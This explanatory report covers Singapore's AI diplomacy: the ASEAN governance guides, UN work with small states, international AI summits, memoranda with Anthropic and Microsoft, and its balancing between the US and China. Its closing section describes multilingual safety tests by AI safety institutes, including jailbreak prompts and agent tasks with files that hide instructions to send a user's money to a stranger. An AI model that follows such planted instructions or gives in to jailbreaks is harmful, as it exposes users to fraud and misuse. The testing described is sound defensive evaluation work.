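# Singapore's AI diplomacy: the ASEAN guides, international summits, bilateral agreements, and relations with the United States and China

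## Why does Singapore pursue AI diplomacy, and what tools does it have?

Singapore's government uses AI diplomacy to influence how other countries govern artificial intelligence and to keep its own access to the technology. It works through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, a regional grouping that decides by consensus), the United Nations, the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and agreements with individual governments and companies. Singapore has about 6 million people, and none of the companies that build the most capable models are based there. It cannot make other countries follow its rules, so it mostly writes guidance that others may copy, shares testing tools and hosts meetings.

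Singapore pursues AI diplomacy because its economy depends on foreign trade and investment. It began in 1965 as a city-state with no natural resources and no hinterland (Wong, 2025, *PM Lawrence Wong at the S Rajaratnam Lecture 2025*), and grew by trading and courting foreign investors. According to *Threading the Needle* (Liow, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, while the United States is its largest foreign investor, with more than $467 billion in cumulative investment and nearly 6,000 companies in the city.

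Decisions about AI in Brussels, Washington or Beijing quickly affect Singapore. They can determine where a Singapore company may sell a product, which chips a local data centre may buy, and which models the country's banks and ministries may run. For decades an open trading order kept that exposure tolerable. In *New Geopolitical Realities*, a speech to a business audience, Sim (2026), a senior minister of state at the foreign ministry, said that this order was over.

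### What Singapore wants

Ministers and official strategies return to three aims: compatible rules for Singapore's companies, access to chips, models and investment, and a voice in rule-making.

Compatible rules matter most to companies that sell across borders. Suppose a Singapore firm offers a customer-service chatbot in Indonesia, Germany and the United States. If each country requires its own tests and paperwork, the firm must produce much the same evidence three times. If regulators accept a common test, or publish a table that matches one country's requirements to another's, the firm can reuse that evidence and add only what differs. Policymakers call this interoperability, meaning that a company that meets one country's AI rules or tests can show with little extra work that it meets another's. The laws need not be identical, but regulators must agree on what a test measures. Singapore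 therefore also works on technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned international standard for testing generative AI.

The aim has become harder to reach as countries' approaches to regulating AI have diverged. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, the May 2026 revision of its national AI strategy, notes that the European Union has enacted comprehensive risk-based regulation, the United States has turned towards deregulation, and other countries are choosing lighter frameworks. Governments of large markets can expect foreign companies to adapt to their rules. Singapore's market is too small for that, which explains its interest in translating between other countries' systems. Translation has limits, since a shared test cannot remove a legal duty that only one country imposes.

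Access is the more pressing concern, because Singapore buys most of its AI from abroad. Its national supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than leading developers use to train their models. Foreign cloud companies provide most commercial computing capacity. The Singapore government expects Amazon Web Services to invest S$23.5 billion by 2028 and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029. The government also uses foreign models heavily. More than 1,500 officers at its technology agency build and maintain digital services with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). Singapore worked with Alibaba, Google, Nvidia and others even on SEA-LION, its own family of language models for Southeast Asian languages.

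In RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), Pong Soon Wu, a doctoral researcher in Singapore, quotes a regional developer who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Pong's answer is entrenchment: other countries have more to lose by coercing a small state if it hosts important infrastructure, and Singapore has more than 70 data centres and more than 25 subsea cables. This is plausible for cables and financial links but weaker for chips and models, because a foreign government can restrict their supply without touching anything in Singapore. Digital minister Josephine Teo has given a different answer. In remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026), she called dependence on a single platform or ecosystem unsustainable and said Singapore tries to stay connected to diverse sources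 of technology.

Singapore argues for a voice in rule-making on grounds of fairness as well as interest. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told a cybersecurity conference in October 2026 that a handful of powerful states and big technology companies must not monopolise the rules (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He also argued that no country, not even a superpower, will control every layer of the technology, so all of them have some reason to negotiate. As a precedent, he said Singapore had found that states could still reach consensus when it chaired a UN working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. However, the UN norms of state conduct in that field are voluntary, so the precedent is better evidence that states can agree on a text than that they will obey it.

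In September 2026, Balakrishnan called at the UN for common AI rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore wants to reduce the influence of the governments and companies it depends on for chips, models and investment, so it has to ask for a larger say without giving them a reason to withdraw.

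### Who acts, and what they have to offer

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), under Teo, leads AI policy at home and abroad. Its agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), writes Singapore's AI frameworks, chairs the ASEAN working group on AI and carries out much of the technical cooperation, such as the model safety work described in CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). The foreign ministry, under Balakrishnan, handles the UN and relations with the major powers. In practice the roles overlap, and both ministers spoke about AI in New York during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Singapore has also had a National AI Council since February 2026, chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, but its brief is mainly domestic.

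These bodies promote three Singaporean products abroad. The Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, advises companies on who in the firm should be responsible for an AI system, how much human involvement its decisions need, how to manage its data and operation, and what to tell customers. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in 2024, extends that advice to systems that produce text, images and other content, including on training data, incident reporting and the labelling of AI output. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems against a set of governance principles and produce a report.

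All three are voluntary. A company can show customers a good AI Verify report, but the report is not a licence and offers no legal protection. The Singapore government says this approach lets it test its assumptions before it legislates, and in May 2026 it was still assessing whether it needed a general AI law. Singapore therefore has no comprehensive AI statute to urge other governments to copy, and it usually promotes guidance and software abroad instead. In 2026 it added a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and said it was the first government to do so.

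### The instruments, ranked by legal force

Singapore's international AI commitments come in four main kinds. The table puts them in order, from the most binding to the least.

| Instrument | What a party must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty article, for example in a digital economy agreement (a trade agreement on data and digital trade) | Carry out the article in good faith, as worded | The other party can allege a breach, and can use the treaty's dispute procedure if that procedure covers the article |
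| Memorandum of understanding | Normally nothing in law; the signatories set out cooperation they plan | No legal claim; the project lapses and the relationship may suffer |
| Joint declaration | Normally nothing in law; governments endorse shared aims or principles | Criticism or embarrassment |
| Voluntary guide | Nothing; governments or companies adopt the practices they find useful | No penalty |

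Of these tools, only a treaty article normally creates a legal obligation. The others rank by how definite their promises are. A memorandum usually names the partners and the work, so outsiders can later ask whether the work was done. A declaration tends to state aims without assigning anyone a task, and a guide's readers need not have signed anything.

An agreement's wording matters as much as its rank. If the parties to a treaty "shall" allow something, they have a firm duty to do so. If they "shall endeavour" to promote it, they only have to make a genuine effort, and a breach is very hard to prove. An article that merely recognises the importance of a subject requires almost nothing, even in a binding treaty. Treaties also operate between governments, so a company cannot ordinarily enforce one in Singapore's courts unless Parliament has passed a law to give it effect.

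A document can also be binding when its title suggests otherwise. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because the text recorded commitments to which both governments had consented. Governments that want a memorandum to be non-binding therefore usually say so in the text and avoid words such as "shall".

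Such a memorandum may commit the parties to little, as a recent one between MDDI and Anthropic shows. In October 2026, the two sides agreed to hold technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models for safety and security, and to cooperate on building skills and on responsible adoption. Koh reported that, according to Anthropic's head of policy for the region, Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported in June on a similar memorandum with Microsoft, which covers joint work on testing and an exchange of governance practices. Companies cannot conclude treaties, so Singapore has to deal with them through agreements of this kind or ordinary contracts.

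Agreements with weak legal force can still have an effect. In 2021 Singapore and the United States concluded three memoranda on cybersecurity, covering the public, defence and financial sectors. The following year they set up a regular Cyber Dialogue, which Liow credits with further exchanges between their agencies. Non-binding texts are also quick to agree and easy to revise, which is useful when the technology changes every few months, and they attract governments that would refuse a legal duty. A guide can acquire force later if a regulator writes it into law or a large customer writes it into a contract. Until then, judging whether a memorandum, declaration or guide has changed anything requires evidence of what people did afterwards.

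### Refusing to choose sides

Singapore's choice of partners follows its wider foreign policy of not choosing between the United States and China. Liow traces political officeholders' use of this language to September 2012, when Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, warned an audience at the Central Party School in Beijing that states in the region might be forced to choose. Lee's successor, Wong, called Singapore neither pro-China nor pro-America but "pro-Singapore" in The Star's *We are pro-Singapore* (2024). A year later he spoke of wanting many best friends rather than only one, according to The Star's *Singapore PM on relations with big powers, US tariffs* (2025). *Singapore ‘always chooses Singapore’s side’ amid US-China rivalry* (Yeo, 2026) quotes defence minister Chan Chun Sing in its headline.

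Singapore takes public positions and does not try to keep an equal distance between powers, but it refuses a standing alignment that would settle every later question in advance. It condemned the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, but supported the United States over Iraq in 2003 and gives American forces access to its air and naval bases. After a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, Singapore spoke up for international law, and many observers linked that stance to China's seizure of Singaporean military vehicles later that year. Teo Chee Hean, then senior minister, said in 2022 that Singapore has views and chooses "principles".

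Liow argues in the Belfer Center's *Threading the Needle* that great powers pay little attention to small states that do not affect their interests, so Singapore must make itself useful enough to both the United States and China that neither would want to force it to choose. Liow also argues that Singapore's refusal to choose is more an expression of sovereignty than a hedging strategy. That distinction is hard to maintain, because Liow describes a country that takes the opportunities each power offers while limiting its exposure to their rivalry, which most scholars would call hedging. The sovereignty claim is more convincing as an explanation of why Singapore's leaders state the policy so publicly, since a state that was only hedging might prefer to keep quiet.

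Liow warns the great powers that pressure can backfire by creating distrust or driving a small state towards the other side. Pressure can also work without the state declaring a choice. In 2020 Singapore's telecoms operators picked Ericsson and Nokia for their main 5G networks, although the government had never formally banned the Chinese supplier Huawei. In Liow's reading, the worry was that further American restrictions might cripple a network built on Huawei equipment. Huawei remained a supplier for other parts of the system.

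The government applies this principle to AI initiatives case by case. When members of parliament asked in September 2026 about two new groupings, the US-led Pax Silica and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organisation, MDDI (2026) replied that participation in any initiative depends on its objectives, the areas of common interest, how it fits with Singapore's existing engagements, and the country's overall interests. The ministry added that comparing initiatives one to one was less meaningful than considering the whole relationship with each partner. These criteria are so broad that almost any decision could satisfy them.

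How long Singapore can keep working with both the United States and China is uncertain. Balakrishnan said in July 2026 that neither power was forcing ASEAN's members to choose, according to AsiaOne's *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides* (2026). Liow sees the room for manoeuvre shrinking, and Lee conceded as early as 2018 that ASEAN might one day have to choose. By November 2026, Prime Minister Wong accepted that some division between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable, according to CNA's *Some US-China bifurcation may be inevitable, but Singapore still has room* (2026). He said Singapore could continue to do business with both countries as long as they do not collide.

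## What has Singapore led in ASEAN and among small states at the United Nations?

Singapore has influenced AI guidance more in ASEAN than anywhere else abroad. ASEAN adopted two voluntary guides on AI, in 2024 and 2025, and both closely follow Singapore's frameworks. At the UN, Singapore has mostly shared its experience with other small states and supported processes led by other governments.

### The 2024 guide

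ASEAN's digital ministers launched the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, with two further chapters for policymakers. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, and leaves generative AI for a later text. It is meant for commercial, non-military uses, although the wording is ambiguous about dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications.

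The guide is voluntary. It does not replace existing or future national laws, which companies must obey whether or not they use the guide. Its main political backing is ASEAN's *2024 Singapore Declaration* (2024), in which ministers agreed to encourage responsible use of data by adopting regional frameworks, including this guide.

The guide has seven principles, each with some practical advice:

- Transparency and explainability: tell people when AI is in use and explain its decisions. If nobody can explain a model's workings, keep an audit trail and check that it gives repeatable results.
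- Fairness and equity: test regularly for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety: assess risks before deployment and protect systems against attacks such as the poisoning of training data.
- Human-centricity: design for people's benefit, and avoid interfaces that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.
- Privacy and data governance: comply with data protection law and control who can see the data.
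- Accountability and integrity: make named people responsible for a system and its errors.
- Robustness and reliability: check that the system copes with unexpected inputs.

Four components turn these principles into company procedure. The first, internal governance, covers who in the company approves and oversees AI. ASEAN suggests an ethics board drawn from several disciplines, but accepts that this may be too much for a small firm. The second is deciding how much control a human keeps over the system's decisions. The third, operations management, covers the system from defining the problem through data collection and modelling to monitoring after launch. The fourth is communication with the people affected, including ways for them to complain or ask for a human to review a decision.

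The most specific part of the guide is the procedure for deciding how much human involvement a system needs. A company states what it wants the system to do, then estimates how severe any harm could be, how many people it could reach and how likely it is. It places the system on a grid of severity against probability and chooses one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person supervises it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it.

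Suppose a retailer in Jakarta receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs and wants software to reject the weakest candidates. A wrongful rejection affects someone's livelihood, so severity is high. If the software learned from records of mostly male past employees, it may well mark women down, so probability is high too. The guide therefore points to a human in the loop, which means the software may rank the candidates but a recruiter must decide whom to reject. ASEAN also warns about "rubber stamping", in which people get used to approving whatever the system proposes. That is a danger here because spending even one minute on each application would take about 67 hours. The retailer could record its assessment in the guide's template and use that record in an audit or to answer a rejected applicant's challenge.

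A less careful retailer could reach a different answer. The guide leaves each company to define harm and estimate its probability, and no outside body checks the result. Its risk categories are also loosely drafted. It defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, and minimal risk as low on both. Read literally, these definitions cover every combination of severity and probability, leaving none for the guide's medium-risk category. A company can work around this, but a regulator would have to redraft the scheme before copying it into law.

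ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote governance tools to businesses and raise public awareness. For the region, it proposes setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the guide to cover generative AI and compiling examples from organisations that apply the guide.

### The 2025 expansion for generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, unveiled on 17 January 2025, fulfilled the second regional proposal. ASEAN wrote it for policymakers to use alongside the first guide, whose principles and definitions still apply.

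The expansion covers six risks that the 2024 guide identified: mistakes that sound convincing because the system seems human; factual errors and disinformation; deepfakes, impersonation and fraud; intellectual property infringement; loss of privacy and confidentiality; and the spread of biases in the training data. It also discusses risks from much more advanced models, which ASEAN did not consider widespread in the region in early 2025.

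Its recommendations cover nine policy areas: accountability, the data that models learn from, trustworthy development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways to show where an image, recording or text came from), safety and alignment research, and uses of AI that benefit the public.

Accountability is harder to assign for generative AI because several firms may control parts of one product. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer false information, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it, or the bank. The 2024 guide had already suggested that policymakers and developers work out a framework for sharing responsibility.

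The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the first guide "relatively business-friendly" in its commentary *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, and the description also fits the expansion. It recommends that companies disclose the types of data they train on, but only within reasonable commercial bounds, and it repeatedly balances disclosure against the protection of business secrets.

### How much came from Singapore

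Singapore published its own version of each ASEAN text first. The second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework came out in January 2020, four years before the first ASEAN guide. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI came out in May 2024, less than eight months before ASEAN expanded the guide.

| Subject | Singapore's text | ASEAN's text |
|---|---|---|
| Company procedure | Internal governance, level of human involvement, operations management, stakeholder communication (2020) | The same four components in the same order |
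| Human involvement | Grid of severity and probability; human in, over or out of the loop (2020) | The same grid and the same three arrangements |
| Principles | Two: decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair; systems should be human-centric (2020) | Seven, which include those ideas |
| Generative AI risks | Six, including the alignment of models with human values (discussion paper, 2023) | Six, with a separate heading for deepfakes and fraud but none for alignment |
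| Generative AI policy | Nine areas (May 2024) | The same nine areas in the same order |

ASEAN adopted the structure of Singapore's frameworks almost whole and made its largest additions to the principles. The 2024 guide also refers readers to Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, self-assessment guide for companies and advice on redesigning jobs, and to an ethics certificate from the Singapore Computer Society. Three of the guide's six use cases are set in Singapore: a hospital bill predictor from the company UCARE.AI, a schools project and the government's rules for its own language-model products. The guide's expansion gives the economic value of generative AI to the Asia-Pacific in Singapore dollars.

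For the 2024 guide, ASEAN also consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's ethics guidelines, and cited American work on risk management. But a general international consensus does not easily explain why the guide's headings match Singapore's in the same order, because organisations that agree on principles can arrange them in many ways.

*ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, published by IMDA, states that IMDA led the development of the 2024 guide in consultation with ASEAN's members, partner governments and companies. The working group, which IMDA chairs, led the expansion of that guide into a second one. This is IMDA's account of its own work, and it does not show who drafted individual passages, but it is still reasonable to call Singapore the lead author of the first guide. The working group is formally the author of the second guide, which is evidently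 modelled on a Singaporean framework.

### The working group and the instruments that followed

Senior officials set up the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance in Phnom Penh in March 2024, a month after the first guide proposed it. In January 2025 digital ministers widened its role to leading and coordinating AI initiatives across ASEAN. It can now develop regional frameworks and industry-specific assessments, commission joint research and train officials. It advises the senior officials who run ASEAN's digital cooperation but has no power to regulate companies or member states.

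The expansion is the group's most substantial output. The group has also run training and seminars, often with companies. In June 2025 it met in Singapore alongside a Microsoft seminar on the AI economy, and in September alongside a course for policy leaders that involved Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. These companies bring expertise and money that smaller governments lack, but they also sell products those governments may later need to regulate.

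Other governments have begun to treat the working group as ASEAN's point of contact on AI. Ministers adopted a joint statement on trustworthy AI in January 2026, according to *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The text the ministry published names the working group as a channel for cooperation on AI safety.

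Malaysia, rather than Singapore, championed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which was one of the priority projects of its 2025 ASEAN chairmanship, according to MyDIGITAL's *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK TO ADVANCE AI SAFETY* (2025). Leaders adopted the network's founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and non-binding, and is meant to support existing bodies, including the working group, with expertise and policy advice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

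The network has been slow to start. By January 2026, digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and Malaysia had secured the secretariat for Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). In July, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising that members would formally establish the network by the end of the year (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

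The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) has much greater legal force. ASEAN's members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and is due to enter into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after signing.

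DEFA is a binding treaty, but it does not turn the guides into law, and how far it constrains members on AI depends on the wording of its AI provisions. At the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, described likely first projects in digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but none in AI governance. These projects would help companies that trade across borders, but they would not make it easier for a firm to have its AI tests accepted in another country.

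Singapore will have a better chance to shape ASEAN's next steps on AI when it takes over the chair from the Philippines in 2027. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reported in June that digital minister Josephine Teo plans to help small businesses use AI, invest in shared language models and governance toolkits, and align members' approaches to AI governance. Teo also criticised a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", arguing that few countries can own every layer of the technology and that countries should concentrate on governing it well and choosing their partners. The chair sets the agenda and can give a subject more time, but decisions still need every member's consent.

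### Have the guides changed national policy?

Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, called the 2024 guide a "baseline standard" for the region, which describes what ASEAN hopes for. A national policy that adopts the guide, or a company that changed its practice because of it, would be better evidence that the guide serves as one.

Brunei is the clearest example of the first. Its technology regulator has issued a voluntary guide that is aligned with ASEAN's and has nearly the same title. A government with a small staff could save much work by starting from a text its neighbours had already agreed on.

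Vietnam has gone much further than the guides. Its National Assembly passed a law on artificial intelligence in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law classifies systems by risk and places legal duties on companies that supply or deploy the high-risk ones. Vietnam had joined the other members in endorsing both voluntary guides, but it evidently still saw a need for legislation. The law's risk-based method resembles both the guides and the European Union's AI Act, so the similarity alone does not establish where Vietnam got it.

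Evidence from companies is weaker. The use cases in the 2024 guide include the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian platform Gojek and the consultancy EY, but they describe work that was under way before ASEAN published anything. In November 2019, for instance, Singapore's education ministry announced the learning system that the guide features. The cases show that the recommended practices are feasible, but not that the guide caused anyone to adopt them.

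Critics of the voluntary approach can therefore argue that it has changed little. Conscientious companies probably test their hiring software already, and others can ignore the guide without penalty. The guide also gives people whom the software wrongly rejects no right to compensation or even an explanation.

The usual reply is that ASEAN's members differ too much for common binding rules. ERIA's policy brief *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* counts only six members with explicit AI strategies. A government without a strategy is unlikely to have staff who can audit a model or investigate a complaint, and a law it cannot enforce may achieve no more than a guide. Voluntary texts also let officials learn the subject and agree on terms before they legislate.

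This is a good argument against imposing one detailed AI law on every member at once, but a weaker one against any binding commitment, because DEFA binds the same unequal countries. It accommodates their differences by letting members that are ready start particular projects while others join later. ASEAN could do something similar for AI, perhaps starting with a duty to report serious incidents or to accept one another's test results. However, DEFA took more than three years to negotiate, and AI rules agreed at that pace could be out of date by the time members signed them.

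A voluntary guide is most useful to a government that wants to act but lacks the staff to write its own policy. ASEAN members that have already chosen to legislate benefit more from the common vocabulary it offers. If Vietnam's regulators and Singapore's testers mean the same thing by "human oversight", the interoperability Singapore wants is easier to achieve.

### Small states at the United Nations

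Singapore founded the Forum of Small States (FOSS) at the United Nations in 1992, and the forum now has 108 members. They range from wealthy city-states to poor island countries, but all have few diplomats to cover many negotiations. Singapore later added a digital branch, Digital FOSS, through which members exchange experience and train officials.

In September 2024, around the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States*. It collects practices and lessons from Digital FOSS members on developing and governing AI with limited data, money and specialist staff. Governments can use whichever parts they find useful and are not committed to act on any of it. Rwanda's involvement matters because other governments could easily dismiss advice from Singapore alone as suited only to a rich city. Because the playbook draws on members' experience,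 it also reflects Singapore's own approach less than the ASEAN guides do. The best test of its influence will be whether ministries that had no AI policy in 2024 use it to write one.

At the same summit, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which governments pledged to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Singapore took part in the negotiations, but Sweden and Zambia led them. One of Singapore's senior AI officials, He Ruimin, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended both a panel and a dialogue. Members served in a personal capacity, so their proposals were not Singapore's official positions.

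The General Assembly agreed the details in August 2025, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and report on it each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments and other participants discuss those findings and compare approaches, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could be particularly useful to small states, since few of their governments have the resources to produce such a scientific assessment themselves.

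Neither body can write rules or require a company to test a model. At the UN in September 2026, Balakrishnan called for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new institution, which went considerably beyond the powers governments had given either body.

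## What has Singapore agreed to at AI summits and with the UK, Australia and other partners?

Singapore endorsed the main declaration at each of the four international AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026. Its digital economy agreements have more legal force than those declarations, although their articles on AI require little. The most tangible results have come from a network of government institutes that test AI models together.

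### The four summits

The UK convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Josephine Teo attended for Singapore, and Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, joined by video. Computer Weekly lists 28 countries as signatories, including Singapore, the United States and China, plus the European Union. They accepted that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, support research and meet again, but set no limits on any model.

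Singapore also joined a smaller session on the second day, where governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The group did not include China, and the only governments in it besides the G7 countries and the EU were Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. Lawrence Wong, who had become prime minister six days earlier, took part by video. In an annex, they said they intended to have their AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models, work together. The next day, 27 countries, including Singapore, and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers said they would work on thresholds at which a model's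 risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. That month, Singapore also designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. Its statement focused more on access, jobs and AI's environmental impact. Singapore and China signed it, but the United States and the UK refused, as Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*.

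MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three pieces of work that Teo brought to Paris: a joint testing report with Japan, the results of an exercise in which people tried to make models misbehave, and a pilot scheme for testing generative AI applications. The pilot became a permanent scheme. Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the scheme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026 and that Singapore was preparing to accredit the testing companies.

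Singapore endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Oneindia (2026), as did the United States, the UK and China. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it. Its seven themes include secure and trusted AI, economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. The principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026). Teo attended, and Singapore had co-chaired the summit's science working group with India and Canada. The group's main product was a virtual network of institutions that use AI in scientific research, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

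### Calls for control of frontier models in late 2026

Singapore endorsed more demanding language in September 2026, when Wong was one of 22 leaders, ministers and officials who signed the statement in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Wong was endorsing a stricter rule than his own government applies, since Singapore has no general law requiring such tests.

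He followed this up on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes his plan, which he modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely, and only later consider a wider framework. Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that organisations using the models also run into failures that no existing rule requires them to report. The proposal is small enough for a few governments to start without a treaty, but it depends on companies and users admitting their failures, which they have little reason to do in a voluntary pilot.

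Less than two weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, and the policymakers among them promised secure channels for whistleblowers. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Singapore is not among the signatories. Its absence is weak evidence of an objection, because 14 of the other 19 countries represented in the September call are also missing, including Germany and Australia.

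### The institutes that test models together

The annex to the Seoul Declaration led to more practical work than any other summit text. In November 2024 Singapore became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

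The network presented its second joint test in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, according to the summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). The test addressed a problem of particular interest to Singapore, which is that developers do much of their safety work in English but people use the models in many other languages. In MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit*, Teo explained that companies build applications on top of large language models, and an application might give medical advice in Japanese or Korean.

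*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing worked. The testers began with 699 English prompts. Most asked about violent crime, other crime, private information or intellectual property infringement, and 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The institutes then translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new ones.

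Singapore's institute tested the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the same answers, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Answers in other languages were usually a little worse than those in English, though within about 10 to 15%. Privacy was an exception, as English answers scored below those in the best of the other languages. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably.

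The results for the machine judge may be more useful to other testers. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then helped. One prompt was about DNA-testing a lock of hair from a named man. The model gave practical advice about the hair root and storage, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped someone test another person's DNA. A government that tested only in English and used a model to mark the answers would miss many such failures.

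The scores call for caution because they come from a single run in each language, most languages had few reviewers, and both models are now well behind the frontier. The reviewers also had to decide whose law applied. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law. Two regulators can therefore run an identical test and still disagree about what counts as a failure, which matters for interoperability.

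The network published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led the work on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part, in which two models each attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

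The two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are not directly comparable with the chat results, because an agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless job or, on some tasks, by using its tools badly. The machine judges also did worse than they had on chat, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

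In the second exercise, reviewers could see the machine's verdict before giving their own. For the third, Singapore kept the machine verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the reviewers, and the institutes used two machine judges instead of one.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and concentrated its work on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute announced its first guide to good practice after a meeting in Seoul that year.

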